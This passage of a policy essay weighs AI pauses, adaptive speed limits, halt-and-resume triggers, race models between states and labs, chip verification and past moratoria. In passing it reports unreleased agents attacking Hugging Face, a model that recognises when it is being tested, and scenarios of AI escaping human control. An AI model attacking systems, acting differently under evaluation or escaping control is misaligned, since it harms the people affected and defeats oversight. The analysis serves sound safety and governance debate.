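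The claim about investment is partly right. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI itself. AI therefore looks like a third force behind progress, but compute was still growing, so METR's finding explains why progress sped up without showing that it would continue without new money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, so a collapse in investment would badly hurt progress.

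It is less clear that a pause would cause a collapse. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and Rodriguez thinks people have barely begun to use what those models can do. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a "hardwired pause", in which factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run approved models. These chips would become a better investment, because a new model would no longer make them obsolete within months.

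This plan would also phase out the older chips that can train models. That could make the pause harder to break, but it could also make it harder to end. The plan's supporters think the pause could last a decade or more, and by then anyone who wanted to resume would have to rebuild much of the industry's training capacity.

Barnett fears that knowledge of how to build AI will spread beyond control, while wolajacy fears that progress will be impossible to revive after a pause. If algorithms are nearly impossible to take back, developers would not have to start from nothing after a pause. Both could still be partly right if small groups kept improving AI in secret while funding for giant training runs disappeared.

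A mistaken pause might also be hard to recognise. A reader at Overcoming Bias points out that when one region blocks a technology, others adopt it, and their results show roughly what the first region is missing. If the whole world paused, nobody could make that comparison.

Finally, a needless halt could make people less willing to accept a necessary one. The US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in June 2026. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the campaigner Liron Shapira calls the reasoning "boneheaded" but welcomes the ban as proof that a government can stop an AI model. One of his hosts replied that improvised regulation looks selective, almost vengeful, and leads the industry to mistrust the government. The ban does show that the government has this power, but a government that has used it badly once may get less cooperation the next time.

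### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The dam example assumes that information arrives on its own. Economists who model AI adoption disagree about whether it does, so they give different advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time, even if it hardly uses the technology. Industries that come to depend on AI may be unable to give it up later. The best policy is then to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman favour combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

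Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sector gains 1 from using AI for a year and loses 20 if AI proves dangerous that year. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the expected loss is 2, so the sector should wait. If better evidence lowers the chance to 3 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and the sector should start. A sector that would lose only 5 can start immediately, because its expected loss is 0.5 even at a 10 percent chance. A separate limit for each sector can therefore work better than one rule for the whole economy.

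Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and proportional to AI's productivity, adoption should be slower when that productivity grows faster. A more productive AI does more harm when it goes wrong, so it is more valuable to learn whether it will go wrong before adopting it.

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that people discover harms only by using AI. In that case, a delay postpones the benefits without revealing the harms, which people would discover sooner by adopting AI faster. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to judge without real use.

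Gans finds the case for moving quickly stronger when people can reverse adoption, so it is weakest when the first serious harm is permanent. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in Project Syndicate, he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

Small experiments help most when they teach as much as the full project but risk much less damage. Suppose people can learn about the dam only by building, but a dam a tenth of the size would teach them as much. It earns 1 at first. If the news is good, they build the rest and get 50, and if it is bad, they lose 4. At even odds, the experiment is worth 1 + 25 − 2 = 24, compared with 15 for building the whole dam at once and 5 for waiting. If the small dam could do as much damage as the large one, the experiment would be worth only 1 + 25 − 20 = 6. A school can limit the harm from an AI tutor by trying it in one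 classroom and stopping if the pupils learn less. A small trial offers less protection against loss of control, because one escaped system might do as much damage as many.

Both models are also mainly about how fast people adopt AI, which is a different decision from whether to train a stronger model. Slow adoption would not have stopped the unreleased agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### An adaptive speed limit

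*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. In each period, the regulator caps the scale at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, so the cap changes as new evidence arrives. The firm chooses freely up to the cap and pays nothing.

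They prove that no other policy guarantees society more in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however keen on risk it is. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than by controlling development directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. A firm that knows more may stop below the cap, and they also prove that this never leaves society worse off.

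Suppose the technology brings society either a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, and brings the firm either a gain of 200 or a loss of 200. The firm will go ahead unless it thinks the chance of harm is above 50 percent, while society would want it to stop if the chance is above about 9 percent. A firm that holds back must therefore have seen strong evidence of harm, and society benefits from its restraint.

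Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon partway through. If the regulator instead rewarded firms for reaching the cap, a worried firm would have a reason to continue, and the regulator would later regret the reward. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the two economists found that policies without such a guarantee can do extremely badly. The worst case for these policies is a firm that stays mildly optimistic because the bad news has not arrived yet.

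The advice fails if the firm is more cautious than society. Its restraint may then waste benefits, and the regulator might need to encourage it to go faster. The guarantee also covers only what the regulator doesn't know about the firm. The regulator still needs its own estimate of the probability that the technology is dangerous, so people who see AI as a tool would set a very different cap from people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should enforce it.

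They think the 2023 call for a six-month pause now "seems premature", because stronger models caused no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. This argument is fair but limited, since they were writing in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and a risk can be real even if it doesn't materialise. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, a September essay, likewise accepts that political inaction was justifiable at first, but argues that the balance of evidence changed over the summer and that voters should take control now.

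### Triggers for stopping and resuming

Instead of halting today or waiting indefinitely, governments can agree in advance on what would make them halt AI development and what would let it resume. AI companies have made promises of this kind, but with exceptions. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez.

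A trigger for halting AI development has to be set low enough that the halt takes effect before the danger arrives. Suppose the danger depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, that this speedup doubles every six months, and that a halt takes a year to put into force. The speedup will double twice in that year, so the trigger has to be set no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. Since nobody knows the dangerous level, the trigger should probably be lower still. It should also depend on things people can check before training begins, such as the compute a company plans to use or how the previous model behaved.

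The rule must also cover inconclusive tests, as happened with Astra. If development continues by default, companies may continue developing a model that recognises when it is being tested. Stopping by default will give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests, but they may have to stop often.

A halt also needs a rule for when development can resume. Without one, even a halt meant to be brief might never end, which gives companies strong reason to fight it and investors strong reason to leave. An end date alone is not enough. The six-month pause proposed in March 2023, for example, could have ended that autumn even if no one had learned anything. If the halt instead ends only when a condition is met, that condition may never be met, since the experts who would have to agree that superintelligence is safe disagree about what it is. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting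 their halt, but they leave the decision to a council that acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place.

One solution is to combine a condition with regular review dates. Governments would then have to decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree at a review. A halt that lapses unless they renew it is unlikely to become permanent by accident, but it is more likely to end too soon than one that continues until they lift it. People who think a catastrophe is the only irreversible mistake will prefer a halt that continues by default.

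The trigger for resuming development should be stricter than the one for stopping it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government stopped development whenever models failed seriously in more than 1 percent of realistic tests and restarted it at 0.9 percent. Chance variation in the results could then stop and restart development every few months. Requiring a rate below 0.2 percent before restarting would avoid this. Development could then resume in small steps, with new tests after each one, much as Bostrom would launch a system only if it kept passing its tests.

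*AI pause can be the best course of action* says people might want to restart if alignment researchers make a breakthrough or a rival country gets close to building transformative AI. The second case needs its own trigger, because a country would not keep to a halt that its rivals were ignoring. But that trigger is the easiest to abuse. Like OpenAI's exception for competitors, it gives anyone who wants to resume a reason to accuse someone else of cheating, so the agreement would have to specify what counts as evidence and who examines it.

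## Whether a halt or a limit would hold

A trigger for halting is useful only if the countries that agreed to it actually halt. The usual objection is that they won't, because each country does better by racing, whether or not its rival halts. Whether racing is better depends on how bad a shared catastrophe would be and how much of the risk each country creates itself.

### When racing stops paying

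In an example with invented figures, two equally strong countries each choose whether to stop developing advanced AI or to race. Both face a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if only one races, and a 30 percent chance if both do. The table shows one country's expected payoff, and the other's is the same with the roles reversed.

| What the two countries do | Catastrophe costs nothing | Catastrophe costs each country 200 | Catastrophe costs each country 400 |
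|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, its rival stops | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| It stops, its rival races | 10 | −30 | −70 |
| Both race | 40 | −20 | −80 |

In the first column, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 80 is better than 50 and 40 is better than 10. Both countries race and get 40, when they could have had 50 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Hashim and Jones see in the AI race. At a cost of 200, each country does best to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races, so the obstacle to a halt is mistrust. At 400, each does best to stop whatever its rival does. Above a cost of 150, stopping is the better response to a rival that stops, and above 300 it is also the better response to a rival that races.

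A country must fear catastrophe more to stop alone than to stop alongside its rival, because stopping removes only 10 points of risk if the rival races, compared with 20 if the rival has stopped too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a shared catastrophe cancels out when each side compares racing with stopping, so even an enormous one doesn't deter the race. That conclusion follows if the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no risk, but not if the rival might stop, because a country that races while its rival has stopped creates the danger itself.

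Officials may not weigh the risks calmly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### A moratorium between self-interested states

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams give up safety to gain speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build on it to ask when two states would each choose a moratorium purely out of self-interest. Their model has four variables:

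- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe is measured against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.
- Technological uncertainty stands for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance that its superintelligence escapes control. If two rivals are equal and uncertainty is set at 0.1, racing while the other has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The 15 percent figure is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, but they do not calculate it from those answers.

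Their formulas give the lowest cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause can hold, and the lowest at which nothing else can:

| Situation | A mutual pause is stable | It is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, winner's advantage 1, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, winner's advantage 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
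| Leader has a 73% chance of winning if both choose alike; otherwise as in the first row | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Leader has a 95% chance; otherwise as in the first row | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause can hold if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that ratio, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the middle column of the invented example, where the outcome depends on trust. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably put the ratio well above 1.6, but an official who expects to recover from a loss of control might not.

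When one state is clearly ahead, the other has more to gain by cutting corners, so the harm from a catastrophe must be greater for a mutual pause to hold. But the leader will probably win anyway, so it is more willing to pause even if its rival races, and its pause may give the rival reason to follow. With a 95 percent chance of winning, the leader always pauses, and its rival keeps racing unless the harm from a catastrophe is above 3.9.

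The risk figure matters less than one might expect. If racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the thresholds in the first row become 2.9 and 5.2. (In these formulas a smaller risk also buys less speed.)

A bigger problem is how the model treats a pause. In the model, pausing removes all the risk, and one of the states still wins superintelligence afterwards. A delay that completely solves the safety problem is far more attractive than the kind of ban Yudkowsky and Soares want. If stopping meant that neither state ever got superintelligence, and each valued that no more than losing safely, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. Someone also always wins in the formulas, so "uncertainty" measures luck in the race, not doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

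Roussel and colleagues admit that the real contest has more than two players and more than one move, and that states don't act as single decision-makers. They think the perceived severity of a catastrophe is rising, citing polls, expert statements and the new government safety institutes, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*. That is no reason to doubt the algebra, but the algebra can't show how severe Trump or Xi thinks a catastrophe would be.

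### Would companies hold back?

Companies face much the same problem, but more of them are competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

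The effect of limiting compute also depends on whether the number of companies is above the critical number. If it is, giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe more likely. With fewer companies, each spends enough of the extra resources on safety to make a catastrophe less likely, so a cap on compute could backfire in an industry with only a few companies. A company that credibly commits to going slower also leads its rivals to slow down.

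*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the takeoff scenario used in the compute-rule model. In the model, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research shares, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears. The gap between these outcomes partly reflects how the model is set up, since Gan assumes that labs put half their compute into capability research and then works out how strongly they must want to win for that to make sense.

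The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development, so it is not a common rule in this sense. Gan expects the labs to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much from speeding up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about companies restraining themselves, because their two companies can watch each other and respond. Safety research moves at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the leading model gets ahead of it. Call safety's speed *g*, as a fraction of a company's top speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If the hazard is constant whenever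 capabilities are ahead of safety, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If it is between that and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can be.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can still last but constant racing can't, because a company gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

With α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at a fifth of the danger, partly because a company that keeps pace with safety gives up much less growth. This is a good reason to redirect resources to safety research, even for people whose real aim is a slowdown.

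Secrecy makes cheating more tempting, because if rivals see a new model only after a delay, a company can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, knowing more about a rival's progress could make the race more dangerous, because teams choose only once and can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. In an agreement that lasts for years, a country or company that spots cheating can retaliate, so openness about unreleased models is probably worth the risk.

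### Slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* also measures it in months rather than years. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from America. They train on the output of American models, a method called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered, so a halt would leave them less to copy.

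If American companies slowed down, China would have less to steal. These companies are far from able to keep out a determined government's hackers, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China could steal it soon afterward. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. If China came close to overtaking, American companies could speed up again.

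Critics reply that the work would continue without America. In September 2025, a month before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited this plan to argue that if America stopped alone, it would give China "an enormous advantage". But the money buys less without the best chips, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

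American companies might also move their own work abroad. On 20 November Trump said he would not let them build data centres outside the country and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Both measures would make it harder to move a frontier project, though neither is aimed at slowing AI down. Engineers can move faster than chips, and they take their ideas with them. A six-month slowdown would probably end before a rival site was ready, but one lasting several years would give engineers and investors a strong reason to leave.

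### What Trump and Xi said

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to create an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control.

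Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major. Even a firm agreement would cover only the use of finished systems. Neither government has announced a limit on training stronger ones, and Bessent said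 American labs must keep their lead.

China's actions are a little more encouraging than the summit. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September 2026, only 3.6 percent of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Beijing's latest AI safety framework, released in September, adds loss of control to its list of risks.

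Chinese officials publicly dismiss warnings of extinction as American fearmongering. But Thorbecke points out that they have little reason to tolerate an AI that threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. In the moratorium model, Beijing may therefore count losing control of AI as a serious harm, whatever its officials believe about extinction. That makes a mutual pause more plausible, though Beijing may still not trust Washington to keep one.

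### Secret projects, armies and surveillance

A limit makes a secret project more valuable because its rivals are not advancing. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a hidden cluster of 10,000 of these chips could reach the training limit in their draft in about 28 hours. A cluster that size draws perhaps 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre, so satellite images would not reveal it.

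Verification therefore has to start with the chips. Inspectors can count new chips as they leave a few factories, then check what the declared ones are doing. The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors and software checks would be enough for companies, which are unlikely to tamper with the hardware in their own data centres. Governments might well tamper, so an international agreement would need physical devices such as network taps, or data centres rebuilt so that they can only run finished models. Without such measures already in place, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time.

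These methods work much less well on "dark compute", the chips that inspectors don't know about. AI auditors could help search company records, and the company could then wipe the auditors' memories to protect its secrets. But it is awkward to rely on AI to police a limit on untrustworthy AI, and people would have to check the auditors' work.

Hodak objected that enforcing Hendrycks's pause would take an exhaustive surveillance state. For the first few years this seems exaggerated, because inspectors would watch chip factories, large data centres and a few thousand specialists, and most people would notice nothing. The objection gets stronger with time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 120 in four years. Governments would then have to watch many more buildings and people, or restrict research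 as the draft agreement does. A permanent ban probably can't avoid most of this extra control, although a short pause can.

Armies will want to be exempt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and American commanders want the same. An exemption for a narrow targeting system may not matter much, but one for general models would matter a great deal. A model that plans campaigns and writes code for an army is the same model the limit is meant to stop, and the exemption would let the army keep it in a classified building.

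### The jump when a pause ends

Chips keep accumulating during a pause unless an agreement limits them too. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes capability research twice as fast. After a two-year halt, a lab would have 16 times the compute, so a transition that would otherwise have taken 18 months would take 6.5 months. The final model would arrive only about a year later than without the halt. A one-year halt would shorten the transition to about 11 months and delay the final model by about five months.

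Researchers would still have had two years to work on safety, which is the point of a pause. But governments would have 6.5 months instead of 18 to notice that something was going wrong. Better algorithms would make the jump even faster. The jump would be most dangerous if the agreement collapsed, because every country would restart at once and none would trust the others.

The AI Futures Project takes the risk of one side breaking out of a halt or limit seriously enough to propose "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy each side's chips that is meant to remove the advantage of breaking out. This drastic measure requires both sides to believe the threat. Milder measures include limiting the production of new chips or making them unable to train large models. A planned restart could also raise the permitted compute in steps.

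### Three earlier moratoriums

| Moratorium | Scope | Compliance | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, voluntary and worldwide | No known violations | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 to December 2017 | New US federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Officials stopped 21 projects, then exempted 10 | Officials replaced it with case-by-case review |
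| Nuclear tests, November 1958 to September 1961 | All tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, without a signed agreement | No known full-scale tests by the three | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the favorite precedent of people who want a pause in AI development. As with AI, the people closest to the work raised the alarm. Eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viruses. About seven months later, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on rules for resuming. Most of the work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the risk, while a few experiments stayed off limits.

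But few laboratories could do these experiments, and nobody was yet making money from them. Genentech, which did the most to commercialise the technique, was founded in 1976. The record of compliance also covers only scientists who worked in the open. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic engineering in biological weapons, and Western scientists knew nothing about it.

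The gain-of-function pause shows what one government can do alone. The US government withheld money for the research and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily, but privately funded and foreign work could continue. A similar funding pause would hardly affect AI companies, because they don't depend on federal grants. It was also unclear which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 officials asked whether it applied to coronavirus experiments they were funding in Wuhan, and they accepted the grant holder's argument that the experiments were not covered. AI companies would have far more money to spend on arguing about whether a training run counts as frontier research.

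Nuclear testing is the closest match to an AI halt, because two hostile powers were competing over a technology that both considered vital. They stopped testing for 34 months on the strength of parallel promises alone, which is more than many sceptics of an AI halt would predict. France, which had made no such promise, tested four bombs during that time. American scientists also secretly carried out about 35 tiny nuclear experiments, each releasing less fission energy than a pound of TNT, reasoning that these did not count as tests.

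The moratorium on nuclear testing ended much like people fear a halt on AI would, with one side suddenly jumping ahead. The Soviet Union announced in late August 1961 that it would resume testing, tested a bomb on 1 September, and exploded more than 50 within about two months, including the largest ever. It had clearly prepared while its promise was still in force. The United States resumed with small underground explosions two weeks after the first Soviet test, and President Kennedy said in 1962 that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

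The 1963 nuclear test ban covered only tests that could be detected from a distance, in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those out, and both countries went on to test more bombs underground than they had above ground. A nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run. The equivalent agreement for AI would limit only the largest declared data centres, which inspectors could check fairly soon. Smaller training runs and work on better algorithms would continue undetected.
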